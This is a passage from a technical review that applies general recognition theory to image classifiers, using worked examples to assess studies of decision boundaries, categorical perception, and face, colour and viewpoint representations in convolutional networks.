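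Suppose the mouth readout is $m + \tfrac{1}{2}me$, where $m$ and $e$ are the values of one mouth pixel and one eye pixel. The weight on the mouth pixel is 1 when $e = 0$ and 1.5 when $e = 1$, so the maps differ at the mouth. If the readout were $m + \tfrac{1}{2}e$ instead, the maps would be identical, with a weight of 0.5 on the eye pixel. Perceptual separability would still fail because the eyes shift the readout, but the eyes would not change how the network uses the mouth.

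## What decision boundaries show about feature interaction

A cut-off turns a readout into a decision, and the decision boundary consists of the images whose readout equals the cut-off. Suppose again that the mouth readout is $m + \tfrac{1}{2}me$, and that the network answers "smiling" when this readout exceeds 1. The boundary is the curve $m = 1/(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}e)$. The mouth pixel has to exceed 1 when the eye pixel is 0, but only 0.67 when the eye pixel is 1 and 0.5 when it is 2. The curve bends because the eyes change the effect of the mouth. However, a boundary can also bend for reasons other than interaction, and it can be straight even when the features interact.

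### Flat in the feature layer, curved in the image

The last step of an ordinary classifier is linear. If $\mathbf{h}$ is the list of activations in the last feature layer, the logit for class $k$ is $\mathbf{w}_k^{\top}\mathbf{h} + b_k$. Classes $j$ and $k$ tie where

$$(\mathbf{w}_j - \mathbf{w}_k)^{\top}\mathbf{h} + (b_j - b_k) = 0$$

This is the equation of a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. The classifier chooses a class when an image's features lie on the correct side of every hyperplane separating that class from another. Each class's region in the feature layer is therefore convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it.

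The activations are a nonlinear function of the image, so the same boundary can be curved in image space. In the example, one unit might compute $h_1 = m$ and another $h_2 = me$. The boundary would then be the line $h_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_2 = 1$ in the feature layer and a curve in image space.

Curvature can also come from the categories themselves. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, derive the best boundary between two equally common Gaussian categories, which is flat if the categories have the same covariance matrix and quadratic otherwise. In one of their examples, both categories are circular Gaussians in a plane, but one has a standard deviation 1.2 times that of the other, and the boundary is a circle. The log odds contain each coordinate and its square but no product of the two coordinates, so the dimensions contribute additively and don't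 interact, even though the boundary is curved.

Conversely, features can interact in the logit even when the boundary depends on only one of them. Suppose the logit for "smiling" is $(m - 1)(1 + e)$ and the eye pixel $e$ is never negative. The boundary is then $m = 1$ for every value of $e$. But raising $e$ from 0 to 1 changes the logit from −1 to −2 when $m = 0$ and from 1 to 2 when $m = 2$, so the interaction contrast is 2. This interaction doesn't affect the boundary because the boundary depends only on the logit's sign, which $e$ never changes.

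### When a readout for one feature ignores another

Some readouts of a layer are unaffected by the eyes even when the layer as a whole is affected, but they may be less sensitive to the mouth. For example, suppose a layer has two units. Changing the mouth from straight to smiling moves the average activations by $\mathbf{a} = (1, 0)$, and widening the eyes moves them by $\mathbf{b} = (0.6, 0.8)$. The two effects add, and each unit has independent noise with a variance of 1.

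The mouth and eyes change a readout with weights $\mathbf{w}$ by $\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{b}$, and its noise has standard deviation $\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert$, so

$$d'_{\text{mouth}} = \frac{\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{a}}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert}, \qquad \text{shift caused by the eyes} = \frac{\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{b}}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert}$$

The noise is the same for all four faces, so the mouth readout is perceptually separable from the eyes exactly when $\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{b} = 0$.

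The obvious readout is $(1, 0)$, which points in the direction of the mouth's own effect. Its d′ is 1, but widening the eyes raises its value by 0.6. The readout $(1, -0.75)$ cancels this shift by subtracting part of the second unit, since $0.6 - 0.75 \times 0.8 = 0$. The smile still raises the readout's value by 1, but noise from the second unit increases the standard deviation to $\sqrt{1 + 0.75^2} = 1.25$, so d′ falls to 0.8. Perceptual separability therefore fails for the first readout but holds for the second in the same layer.

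The best readout that ignores the eyes has a d′ of $\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two effects. It loses no sensitivity to the mouth when the effects are perpendicular, and almost all of it when they are nearly parallel.

Training a readout for accuracy won't usually produce a separable one. With equal numbers of all four faces and the best fixed cut-off for each readout, $(1, 0)$ classifies 68.4% of mouths correctly, while the separable readout $(1, -0.75)$ classifies only 65.5% correctly. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for fitting a readout, gives weights proportional to $(1, -0.10)$, and widening the eyes still raises that readout by 0.52. So if a trained readout fails the test, a separable readout of the same layer may still exist.

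The experimenter must also choose a readout for the eyes, and the pair of readouts determines whether perceptual independence holds. Here the correlation between the two readouts' noise is the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors.

| Mouth readout | Eye readout | Eyes shift the mouth readout by | Mouth shifts the eye readout by | Correlation |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $(1, 0)$ | $(0.6, 0.8)$ | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
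| $(1, 0)$ | $(0, 1)$ | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| $(1, -0.75)$ | $(0, 1)$ | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |

The first pair of readouts has none of the three properties: perceptual independence, separability of the eyes from the mouth, and separability of the mouth from the eyes. The second pair has the first two properties but not the third. With the third pair, both features are separable, but perceptual independence fails. No pair of readouts from these two units can respond to both features and have all three properties. In a larger layer, giving weight to unrelated units could cancel the correlation, but it would add more noise.

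### What the network's own weights settle

If a network was trained to classify the mouth as "smiling" or "straight", training has already determined the mouth readout. It is the difference between the two logits, and we know its weights. Knowing the readout lets us distinguish perceptual from decisional failures only if we have already decided which directions in the layer count as the perceptual dimensions.

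The reason is a cancellation that Schulte, Rügamer and Nagler (2025) describe for neural networks in general in *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations*. Suppose a layer's activations $\mathbf{h}$ enter the next step as $A\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $\mathbf{h}$ with $Q\mathbf{h}$ and $A$ with $AQ^{-1}$ leaves the output unchanged for every image. Their paper is about estimating causal effects and doesn't mention GRT. The conclusions that follow about perceptual and decisional separability are derived from the cancellation and are not published findings.

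Take the tilted bound $x_1 = 1 + 0.4x_2$ from the earlier examples. As a readout, it has weights $(1, -0.4)$ and a cut-off of 1. Applying the same shear $T$ as before to the activations changes the weights to

$$(1, -0.4)\,T^{-1} = (1, -0.4)\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.4 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = (1, 0)$$

If we treat each unit as a perceptual dimension, decisional separability fails in the original network and perceptual separability fails in the sheared one, as in the earlier example. Yet the two networks give identical logits for every image, and we know all the weights in both.

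Schulte and colleagues prove that this dependence on the axes is normal. A linear function that uses only some of the features will use all of them after almost any invertible linear change of the features. Decisional separability requires a function that uses only some features, because the mouth decision must use the mouth axis and give no weight to the eye axis.

They prove a similar result for sums of separate contributions, provided at least one contribution is nonlinear. For instance, $x_1^2 + x_2$ has no interaction term, but substituting the sheared coordinates $x_1 = x_1' + 0.4x_2'$ produces the product term $0.8x_1'x_2'$. A product of two hidden units is therefore not evidence that two image features interact.

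We can fix the axes by using the stimuli, the noise or the units. Using the stimuli means defining the mouth axis as the direction in which a change of mouth moves the average activations, and the eye axis likewise. In these coordinates, the four faces form the same square and the readout has the same tilt in the original and sheared networks, so the failure is decisional in both. However, this definition automatically makes the means separable whenever the two effects are additive. A perceptual failure in the means can then show up only as a nonzero interaction contrast for the layer. This contrast is useful because an invertible linear change doesn't affect whether it is zero.

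To use the noise, we rescale the layer until the noise has the same variance in every direction. We can still rotate the axes, but the angle between the effects of the mouth and eyes no longer depends on which axes we choose. This angle is 90° in both the original and sheared networks, and 53° in the example with $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. It therefore measures how much sensitivity a separable readout would lose. However, the angle does depend on whether the noise comes from pixels, photographs or dropout.

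The remaining option is to treat each unit as an axis. This is less arbitrary in a network whose units replace negative numbers with zero, because a shear would generally require activations that such units can't produce. But a unit need not correspond to a feature, and the axes may differ between training runs. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) shows that, for a large family of models including classifiers, training with unlimited data and computation determines the representation only up to a linear transformation. In experiments, learned representations came closer to being linear transformations of one another as the models and datasets grew.

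Two networks can agree in this way without either having an axis for the mouth. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) distinguishes such agreement from recovery of the factors that generated the data, up to simple changes such as reordering the factors or rescaling each one. If a network recovered the factors that an experimenter had used to draw the faces, its axes would have a meaning outside the network. But such recovery is defined for an assumed data-generating process and the best possible solution to the training problem.

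### Regions without holes

Researchers have also measured the decision boundaries of large classifiers directly, mostly without reference to particular features. In *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) asked whether the set of images that a network assigns to one class has holes. Fawzi and others had already joined pairs of same-class images by nearly straight paths that stayed within the class. But such paths can't rule out holes, since any two points on a ring can also be joined by a path that stays on the ring.

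Swaminathan and Akgün joined four images with the same predicted label into a loop that stayed within the class, then tried to fill the loop with a surface that also stayed within the class. They began with a simple blend of the four images and checked the predicted label at a grid of points. Where the check failed, they divided the surface into smaller patches and moved new points that had the wrong label back into the class. They repeated this until every remaining patch either passed the grid check or had all its corners in the class and spanned a difference of at most about half a grey level per pixel.

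The researchers tested 1,000 loops, one per class, in each of six networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and filled all 6,000. As a control, they ran the procedure on an artificial region with a known hole, and it correctly failed to fill loops around the hole when the hole was at or above the resolution limit. This is good evidence that the tested loops do not enclose large holes, but the researchers checked labels only at sampled points and tested only one loop per class in each network.

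The initial blends also provide evidence that the decision boundaries are curved. Every image in a blend is a weighted average of the same four images, so if the class's region were convex, the whole blend would belong to the class. At least part of the initial blend fell outside the class for 58.5% to 93.5% of loops, depending on the network. Swin-T, a transformer, had the lowest rate, and DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, had the highest. One such failure is enough to show that a region isn't convex, but these percentages don't measure how strongly its boundary curves. The same class has a convex region in the last feature layer, so the curvature in image space comes from the layers before it.

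Training made loops easier to fill. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, Swaminathan and Akgün filled all 2,000 loops in trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 in networks with random weights. The other 643 were unresolved and may still be fillable. The random networks also assigned almost every image to one class until the researchers adjusted their logits, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

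This study tests the shape of regions, not interactions between dimensions. The region defined by $m^2 + e^2 > 1$ has a hole, even though $m^2$ and $e^2$ contribute additively. In the first example of this section, the eyes and mouth do interact, but the "smiling" region has no hole for pixel values of zero or more.

### Stretching near category boundaries

The decision boundary marks only where the response changes. Other experiments measure how quickly the activations change as an image approaches the boundary. The corresponding effect in people is categorical perception, in which two similar stimuli are easier to tell apart when they lie on opposite sides of a category boundary than when they belong to the same category.

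Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2021), in *Categorical Perception*, looked for this in networks by gradually morphing one image into another. In one experiment, they morphed a handwritten 4 into a 9 and measured the distance between a network's activations for neighbouring images. Before training, the distance was roughly constant along the series. After training, it peaked where the network's answer switched from 4 to 9. When they averaged many such series between digits, the peak appeared in all three hidden layers and was larger in deeper layers.

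A convolutional network that classified cats and dogs with about 95% accuracy showed a similar pattern. The early layers had no clear peak at the category boundary and mostly followed changes in the pixels, such as a tongue appearing. The last hidden layer mainly distinguished images on opposite sides of the boundary. But each series of images varies along a single path, and everything that distinguishes a cat from a dog changes together. The experiments therefore test how a layer represents the boundary and can't show whether one feature alters the effect of another.

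Their 2025 paper gives a theoretical reason for the stretching. For two categories, let $P(\mathbf{x})$ be the probability of the first and $L(\mathbf{x})$ its log odds. The sensitivity of category membership to a small change in the stimulus is

$$f_{\text{cat}}(\mathbf{x}) = P(\mathbf{x})\,[1 - P(\mathbf{x})]\,\lVert\nabla L(\mathbf{x})\rVert^2$$

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal argue that a network with noisy units classifies best if its squared sensitivity, relative to the noise, is high where $f_{\text{cat}}$ is high. If the log odds change at a constant rate, as with Gaussian categories of equal covariance, $f_{\text{cat}}$ peaks exactly at the boundary. With unequal covariances, the peak moves towards the category with the larger spread, usually by a small amount. In their tests on handwritten digits and artificial Gaussian data, the trained networks were most sensitive near the boundaries,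 as the theory predicts.

This theory has a consequence for feature interaction that neither paper tests. Even if the mouth and eyes contribute additively to the log odds, $P(1 - P)$ depends on both. Suppose a narrow-eyed face is exactly on the boundary, with log odds of 0, and wide eyes raise the log odds to 2. Then $P(1 - P)$ falls from 0.25 to 0.105. If the network's squared sensitivity matches $f_{\text{cat}}$ exactly, d′ for a small change in the mouth is proportional to the square root of $P(1 - P)$, so d′ is about 1.5 times larger for the narrow-eyed face. The eyes would then alter the hidden layer's sensitivity to the mouth just by moving the face away from the boundary. Testing this would take a grid of images in which the mouth and eyes vary separately.

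However, stretching at the boundary depends on where in the network we measure it and how the network was trained. Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, prove this for a network that has learned the best possible solution for two equally common, round Gaussian categories with equal variances. The network's output probability changes fastest at the boundary. Its logit changes at the same rate everywhere if the network was trained with cross-entropy, the usual objective for classifiers, but changes fastest at the boundary if it was trained to minimise squared error.

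A hidden layer may also stretch in directions that the readout doesn't use. In one of their examples, the boundary is at $x_1 = 0$, and the readout uses only the hidden unit that changes fastest there. Another unit, which the readout ignores, changes fastest at $x_1 = 1$. Between the boundary and $x_1 = 1$, the hidden layer's maximum rate of change rises from 1.01 to 2.04, while the rate that affects the decision falls from 1 to 0.42. A peak in the distance between activations therefore may not be a peak in the evidence.

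These results don't contradict Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal's theory, because the theory assumes noisy hidden units and measures sensitivity relative to that noise, while Panahi and colleagues measure raw rates of change in networks without noise. Their work is also about the boundary rather than feature interaction, because it considers small changes in any direction and doesn't cross two features.

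### How tilt becomes evidence

Of these experiments, the one closest to signal detection theory measured the distributions of evidence themselves. In *Using Artificial Neural Networks to Relate External Sensory Features*, Green, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied how the tilt of a striped patch turns into evidence about whether it leans clockwise or counterclockwise. They first tested people. With clear patches tilted by 0.4° to 2.4° from a diagonal reference line, d′ rose in proportion to the tilt, by about 0.78 per degree. With faint, noisy patches tilted by 7° to 42° from vertical, d′ stopped rising at about 14°, even though accuracy was only 69–79% and could have improved.

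The researchers then trained small convolutional networks of three depths on 10,000 patches with random tilts, contrasts and noise levels, using 30 sets of starting weights for each depth. These networks reproduced both patterns without being fitted to the human data, except that their d′ peaked at about 7° instead of 14°. In the shallowest networks, the researchers also measured the activations behind the decision. For tilts up to 2.8°, the distance between the average evidence for each of the two directions grew in proportion to the tilt, and the spread stayed the same. Over the wider range, this distance peaked at about 6.5°, fell, and then levelled off from 14° to 49°, again with no change in spread.

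A change in d′ in people could come from the means or the standard deviations, but Green and colleagues could see that only the means had changed in the networks. A GRT analysis of a network needs this kind of measurement, but they made it for one dimension and did not test separability.

Higher contrast raised the networks' d′ for tilt without much changing the shape of the curve. With a fixed cut-off on the evidence, these unequal d′ values mean that tilt is not perceptually separable from contrast. A fainter pattern in the same noise carries less information about its tilt, so a failure of separability can simply mean that one feature makes another harder to see.

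The plateau also affects the choice of levels for a factorial design, because the average evidence barely changes with the amount of tilt between 14° and 49°. If a design crossed clockwise tilts of 14° and 42° with a second feature, tilt would have almost no effect at either level of that feature. An interaction contrast near zero would then be weak evidence that the network treats the two features independently.

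## Factorial experiments on networks' internal representations

No published study appears to fit GRT itself to an image classifier, though one would be easy to miss because psychologists and machine-learning researchers use different words for many of the same ideas. The evidence about networks therefore comes from related experiments, in which researchers vary two properties of an image, such as a face's identity and expression, and record how a network's activations change.

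Only some of these experiments can detect an interaction. If one readout can recover identity and another can recover expression from the same layer, the layer carries information about both, but each may still affect the other. An experimenter can also measure whether the two properties move the activations in similar directions, which indicates how much sensitivity a readout of one property would lose by ignoring the other. To find an interaction, the experimenter has to check whether a change of expression has the same effect on the activations for every person.

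The main studies, from 2020 to 2023, all used convolutional networks. Several found trends from early layers to late ones. These trends may not hold in vision transformers, which can combine information from the whole image in their first layer.

### Reading identity and expression from the same layer

The classical view in research on faces is that the brain handles identity and expression in separate pathways, each of which discards information about the other property. If a network worked this way, training it to recognise people would gradually remove information about expression from its later layers. In *Challenging the Classical View*, Schwartz, O’Nell and colleagues (2023) instead predicted that learning to extract one property would also help a network to represent the other, because the two are mixed together in the image.

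They trained small convolutional networks of the same design on different tasks. One learned to recognise 1,503 celebrities and got 26.5% of new images right, where guessing would give less than 0.1%. Another learned seven expressions and reached 63.5%, close to human accuracy on those pictures. For comparison, they trained a network on 21 classes of land scenes and left another with random weights. They ran each of the four conditions with ten sets of starting weights.

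All the networks then received the same photographs, from a collection in which 70 actors each pose the seven expressions. The researchers used views from the front and from 45 degrees to either side. They kept the networks' weights fixed and added linear readouts for identity and expression at several depths. They trained each readout on two viewpoints and tested it on the third. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would give 1.4% for identity and 14.3% for expression.

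| Network trained on | Readout for | Pixels | First layer | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Identity | Identity | 6.3 | 9.6 | 11.9 | 22.7 | 53.8 |
| Identity | Expression | 20.4 | 17.6 | 16.7 | 23.0 | 44.4 |
| Expression | Identity | 6.3 | 9.6 | 6.3 | 14.8 | 20.2 |
| Expression | Expression | 20.4 | 17.2 | 17.3 | 24.9 | 53.4 |
| Land scenes | Identity | 6.3 | 9.5 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 29.6 |
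| Land scenes | Expression | 20.4 | 15.9 | 16.0 | 23.5 | 33.0 |
| Nothing | Identity | 6.3 | 7.9 | 7.1 | 13.6 | 6.1 |
| Nothing | Expression | 20.4 | 16.5 | 16.2 | 15.5 | 16.5 |

In the identity network, readouts for expression improved with depth, from 17.6% in the first layer to 44.4% in the last block. The classical view predicts a decline. Readouts for identity also improved with depth in the expression network.

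The network trained on land scenes complicates the second result. Identity could be read out more accurately from its last block (29.6%) than from the expression network's (20.2%), even though it had never been trained on faces. General training on images is therefore enough to produce this much information about identity, and learning expressions may have contributed nothing specific. The result for expression is better supported, because expression readout was 11 percentage points more accurate from the identity network than from the land-scene network.

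A linear readout can recover more information from later layers, but those layers don't contain more. Each layer is computed from the one before, so it can't contain anything about the expression that was missing from the pixels. The readouts averaged the activations over blocks of 8×8 positions, which may explain why the first layer did worse on expression than the raw pixels.

These accuracies are weak evidence about perceptual separability. The test photographs were taken from a new viewpoint but showed the same 70 people and seven expressions as the training photographs. The expression readout was never tested on an unfamiliar person, so it could have learned each person's smile separately.

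### Perpendicular average effects

Schwartz and colleagues also asked whether identity and expression use the same directions within a layer. They averaged each person's activations over the seven expressions, then found the five directions along which these averages varied most. They did the same for the expressions, averaging over people. The overlap between the two sets of directions is the congruence coefficient,

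$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\cos^2\theta_{ij}$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the $i$th identity direction and the $j$th expression direction. The coefficient is 0 if every identity direction is perpendicular to every expression direction, and 5 if the two sets span the same space.

With only one direction for each property, $C$ is $\cos^2\theta$. In the earlier example, where the effects of the mouth and eyes were $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, $C$ is 0.36. The best readout unaffected by the eyes kept 80% of its sensitivity to the mouth, which is $\sqrt{1 - 0.36}$. Low congruence therefore means that a readout for identity can be unaffected by expression and still lose little sensitivity to identity, provided the noise is about equal in all directions. The coefficient is thus evidence about whether a good separable readout exists in the layer, but the network may use a different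 readout.

Congruence fell from layer to layer in both face networks and in the land-scene network, though it stayed higher in the land-scene network. Training on faces seems to separate identity and expression further, but some of the decline comes from the architecture or from training on images in general.

Part of the difference in congruence between layers could also come from their sizes. Two sets of five random directions in a space of $n$ dimensions have an expected congruence of $25/n$, which is 0.5 for 50 dimensions and 0.05 for 500. A comparison of layers with different sizes needs to account for this baseline. The comparison between networks doesn't have this problem, because networks of the same design have layers of the same size.

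A more serious limit is that averaging removes interactions. Suppose a layer has three units. The first unit is −1 for a straight mouth and +1 for a smile, and the second is −1 for narrow eyes and +1 for wide ones. The third is +1 for the straight mouth with narrow eyes and for the smile with wide eyes, and −1 for the other two faces. If we average over the eyes, the third unit is 0 for both mouths, so the mouth's average effect lies entirely along the first unit. Likewise, the eyes' average effect lies entirely along the second. The congruence is therefore 0, even though the interaction contrast for the third unit is $1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4$.

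Identity and expression could therefore have perpendicular average effects and still interact strongly. *Emergence of Interpretable Functional Specialization in Neural Networks* (2023) describes the finding of Schwartz and colleagues as suggesting "subspace disentanglement". That description fits the averages, but we would need the activations for each combination of person and expression to know whether it fits the whole representation. The photographs allow this analysis because every actor posed every expression.

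### Expressions on unfamiliar faces

A harder test is to read expressions from the faces of people who were not in the readout's training data. Colón, Castillo and O'Toole (2021), in *Facial expression is retained in deep networks trained for face identification*, ran this test on a 101-layer network trained on 5.7 million images to identify people. They used 4,060 photographs of 58 actors from the same collection, with seven expressions and five viewpoints, including full profiles. For each photograph they took the 512 activations of the last layer before the classification step.

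Photographs of the same person formed clear clusters. Within each cluster, full profiles were separate from views closer to the front, and each of these groups clustered loosely by expression. Expression thus affected the representation less than identity or viewpoint did, but a readout could still recover it.

Colón and colleagues trained a separate linear classifier on each viewpoint, leaving out one actor, and tested it on that actor at the other viewpoints. They repeated this for every actor. Accuracy was about the same across viewpoints and ranged from 42.0% for fear to 76.8% for happiness, compared with 14.3% for guessing.

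Such a result rules out a code for expression that is completely different for each person. Soto and colleagues consider this kind of generalisation test much more informative than checking accuracy on the pooled data. But as with position and orientation in V1, a readout can generalise even when the other feature affects its values. To detect this effect, an experimenter would have to compare the whole distribution of values between actors.

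As in Fitousi's experiment, photographs make that comparison hard to interpret, because some actors smile more broadly than others. If a happiness readout gave different values for two actors, the cause might be the network or the acting. Rendered heads that all make the same movement would avoid the problem.

The network that Colón and colleagues used also rescales its 512 activations so that the activation vector always has length 1. Rescaling can create an interaction by itself. Suppose that identity and expression lie on perpendicular axes before this step, and that a smile raises anyone's value on the expression axis from 0 to 1. One person's value on the identity axis is 1 and another's is 3. After rescaling, the smile adds $1/\sqrt{2} = 0.71$ for the first person and $1/\sqrt{10} = 0.32$ for the second. The effects of identity and expression are additive before rescaling but interact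 after it, so it makes sense to run a factorial test both before and after this step.

### Mixed units and separate directions

Parde, Colón and colleagues (2021), in *Closing the gap between single-unit and neural population codes*, studied a face-identification network with the same 101-layer design, using 22,248 photographs of 3,531 people. They showed that single units can give a misleading impression of the layer as a whole. Even if every unit in a layer responds to both identity and viewpoint, the layer does not necessarily process them together.

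Single units carried a surprising amount of information about identity. The researchers measured accuracy as the probability that the network would represent two photographs of one person more similarly than photographs of two different people. This probability was almost 1 with all 512 units and stayed high until they cut the layer to 16 randomly chosen units. It was still 0.80 with four units and 0.72 with two.

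On average, identity accounted for 69.1% of the variance in a unit's activations, and gender for only 0.45%. The figure for identity is somewhat inflated, because with this many people and so few photographs of each, even randomly assigned names would account for about 16% of the variance. Correcting for this lowers the average to about 63%.

The researchers also found that 71.5% of units responded significantly differently to men and women. But with so many photographs, a unit passes that test if gender accounts for as little as 0.07% of its variance. The test also treats photographs of the same person as independent, which makes it too easy to pass. The result for all 512 units together is more convincing. A readout using them identified gender correctly in 91.1% of photographs of people it hadn't been trained on, whereas always answering "male" would have been right for 57%. Accuracy fell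 steadily as the researchers removed units, so many units each carried a little information about gender.

Parde and colleagues then looked for the main directions of variation in the whole layer. Identity, gender and viewpoint separated into different sets of directions, although all three contributed to the response of every unit. This can happen even in a layer with two units, $m + e$ and $m - e$, where $m$ is a value for the mouth and $e$ a value for the eyes. Both units respond to both features, so encoding separability fails for each unit. But half the sum of the units is $m$ and half the difference is $e$, and the interaction contrast is zero throughout. Whether a unit responds to several features therefore depends on the choice of axes.

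This was not a factorial experiment. Each person in the data has one gender, so no one can compare the same person as a man and as a woman, and there is no interaction contrast for identity and gender. Viewpoint varied within people, but not in a balanced grid.

The results don't bear on perceptual independence either. Schwartz and colleagues report that the activations of different units were nearly uncorrelated, with 95% of correlations between −0.17 and 0.17. But they calculated these correlations across all the photographs, whereas perceptual independence applies to one stimulus at a time. They trained their networks with 10% dropout in most layers, so leaving dropout on during testing would be an easy way to examine perceptual independence.

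### Colours on different objects

Taylor and Xu (2021), in *Joint representation of color and form in convolutional neural networks*, came closer to testing interaction. They asked whether a network represents the relations between colours in the same way whatever object has those colours. They tested five networks trained to classify photographs: AlexNet, VGG19, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, which has recurrent connections and imitates the layout of the primate visual system.

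Their images showed 50 objects in 12 colours, with brightness and saturation matched. Otherwise, an apparent effect of colour could have been an effect of contrast. Each object appeared in two versions, one with its surface detail and one as a plain silhouette. In the silhouettes, the objects differed only in outline.

For one object in one layer, the researchers first compared the activations for each of the 66 pairs of colours. They call the resulting pattern of similarities the object's colour space. They then correlated the colour spaces of different objects. A high correlation means that if red and orange are more alike than red and blue on a mug, the same is true on a shoe.

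In all five networks, the colour spaces of different objects were nearly the same in early layers and diverged in later ones. The divergence was much stronger in trained networks than in networks with random weights. Taylor and Xu conclude that training on objects leads networks to code colour and form interactively. They suggest this could be one answer to the binding problem, the problem of how a visual system keeps track of which colour belongs to which object. If late layers already code the combination, the system needs no separate step to join the two.

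In this design, if colour and form have additive effects on the activations, changing an object from red to green moves the activations by the same amount in the same direction, whatever the object, so the distance between its red and green versions is the same for every object. If the distances differ, at least one interaction contrast isn't zero, and neither colour nor form has encoding separability.

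But Taylor and Xu built their colour spaces from correlations between activations, and correlations can differ between objects even when colour and form are perfectly additive. Suppose a layer has four units. Red adds $(1, 1, -1, -1)$ to their activations, green adds $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ and blue adds $(1, -1, -1, 1)$. A mug adds twice the red pattern and a shoe adds twice the green one. Every interaction contrast is zero, and the distance between any two colours is the same on both objects. The correlations are different:

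| Pair of colours | On the mug | On the shoe |
|---|---:|---:|
| Red and green | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Red and blue | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Green and blue | 0.80 | 0.89 |

The least similar pair of colours is green and blue on the mug but red and blue on the shoe. A layer that responds more strongly to form could therefore have more varied colour spaces without any interaction between colour and form. The random networks don't rule this out, because training on objects may well strengthen the response to form. Repeating the analysis with distances instead of correlations would settle the question.

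Matching colour spaces can also hide an interaction. Suppose the network uses one group of units for the colours of mugs and a separate group for the colours of shoes, but arranges the colours the same way in each. The two colour spaces would correlate perfectly, but a colour readout trained on mugs would be useless for shoes. The correlation could also stay at 1 if one object doubled the effect of every colour. The near-perfect agreement in early layers is consistent with independence, but a readout test is needed to show that the colours use the same directions on every object.

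The choice of objects may also affect the size of the result. Taylor and Xu picked the 50 objects, out of a set of 500, whose activations in a late layer of AlexNet differed most. This gives a wide range of forms, which helps in a search for interactions. Typical objects might have more similar colour spaces in the late layers.

### Changes in viewing conditions

In *The development of transformation tolerant visual representations*, Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam applied similar reasoning to objects under different viewing conditions. *Limits to visual representational correspondence* summarises the results for 14 convolutional networks, in which object representations became less invariant from lower to higher layers, whereas invariance increases along the human visual system.

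This need not conflict with the experiments on faces, in which readouts for identity generalised better to a new viewpoint in later layers. The two kinds of test measure different things. A readout generalises if the objects stay on the correct sides of its cut-offs. Invariance in the sense used in *Limits to visual representational correspondence* also requires the relationships among the objects to stay the same.

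For example, suppose a layer places a cup, a shoe and a lamp at 0, 1 and 5 on a line when they are small, and at 0, 4 and 5 when they are large. Cut-offs at 0.5 and 4.5 identify every object at both sizes. But the small shoe is close to the cup and the large shoe is close to the lamp. The three distances between objects are 1, 5 and 4 at the small size and 4, 5 and 1 at the large size, so the two lists have a correlation of about zero. Training a classifier directly optimizes which side of the boundaries each object falls on, but not the distances between objects. *Limits to visual representational correspondence* offers a similar explanation, that networks simply group all the views they have seen of an object under one label.

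In GRT terms, the shoe in this example violates perceptual separability because its position changes with its size. Invariance can therefore fall with depth while accuracy rises, and the fall in invariance is more relevant to separability.

Researchers can also mistake a large effect of one feature for an interaction between features. *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties* describes a test with 25 people seen from eight directions, including from behind. In the middle layers, pictures taken from the same direction produced similar patterns of activation even when they showed different people. The paper presents this as a sign that most units there prefer a particular view. The similarity shows that viewpoint had a large effect, but it isn't evidence of an interaction. An additive layer would produce the same similarity if viewpoint moved the activations by 5 and identity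 moved them by 1. Nor is it strong evidence about single units, since a population can respond strongly to viewpoint through many units that each respond to several features.

### Other meanings of "orthogonal" and "separable"

Shape and category usually go together in photographs, so a network that seems to recognise categories might only be recognising shapes. In *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zeman, Ritchie and colleagues (2020) used two sets of images in which shape didn't predict category. Such a set might pair a snake with a similarly shaped rope. They compared the similarities among each layer's activations with those that shape and category would each predict. Every network they tested carried information about category that shape couldn't explain, and this information peaked in the final layer.

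This removes a confound, which any factorial test has to do first, but it leaves open whether an unusual shape changes the evidence for a category. A network might have separate information about shape and category and still produce much weaker evidence for "animal" when a snake is coiled than when it is stretched out.

"Orthogonal" therefore means something different in each of these studies. For Zeman and colleagues, it means that a layer's information about category doesn't reduce to information about shape. Schwartz and colleagues use it for average effects that point in perpendicular directions, and Taylor and Xu use it for colours that keep the same relations to one another on every object. None of these conditions guarantees perceptual separability for a given readout.

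The word "separable" causes similar trouble. In *A separable neural code in monkey IT enables perfect CAPTCHA decoding*, a neuron is separable if its response to a distorted letter is its response to the letter multiplied by a factor for the distortion. Its response to a string of letters should instead be the sum of its responses to the individual letters. The study found that monkey neurons met both conditions, and that adding the responses to letters made strings much easier to decode than multiplying them. It then tested four convolutional networks for the same property. Three had been trained on about 8 million images of letter strings.

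A neuron or unit that is separable in this multiplicative sense fails GRT's tests. Suppose it responds with 2 to one letter and 6 to another, and a distortion halves these responses to 1 and 3. The response to each letter changes with the distortion, so encoding separability fails. The interaction contrast is $2 - 1 - 6 + 3 = -2$. If we take logarithms first, the contrast is zero, because halving a response subtracts the same amount from its logarithm whatever the letter. An experimenter who finds a nonzero contrast in a unit with positive activations can therefore repeat the calculation on logarithms. If the contrast disappears, the second feature only scales the response to the first.

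## Whether networks use the arrangement of parts

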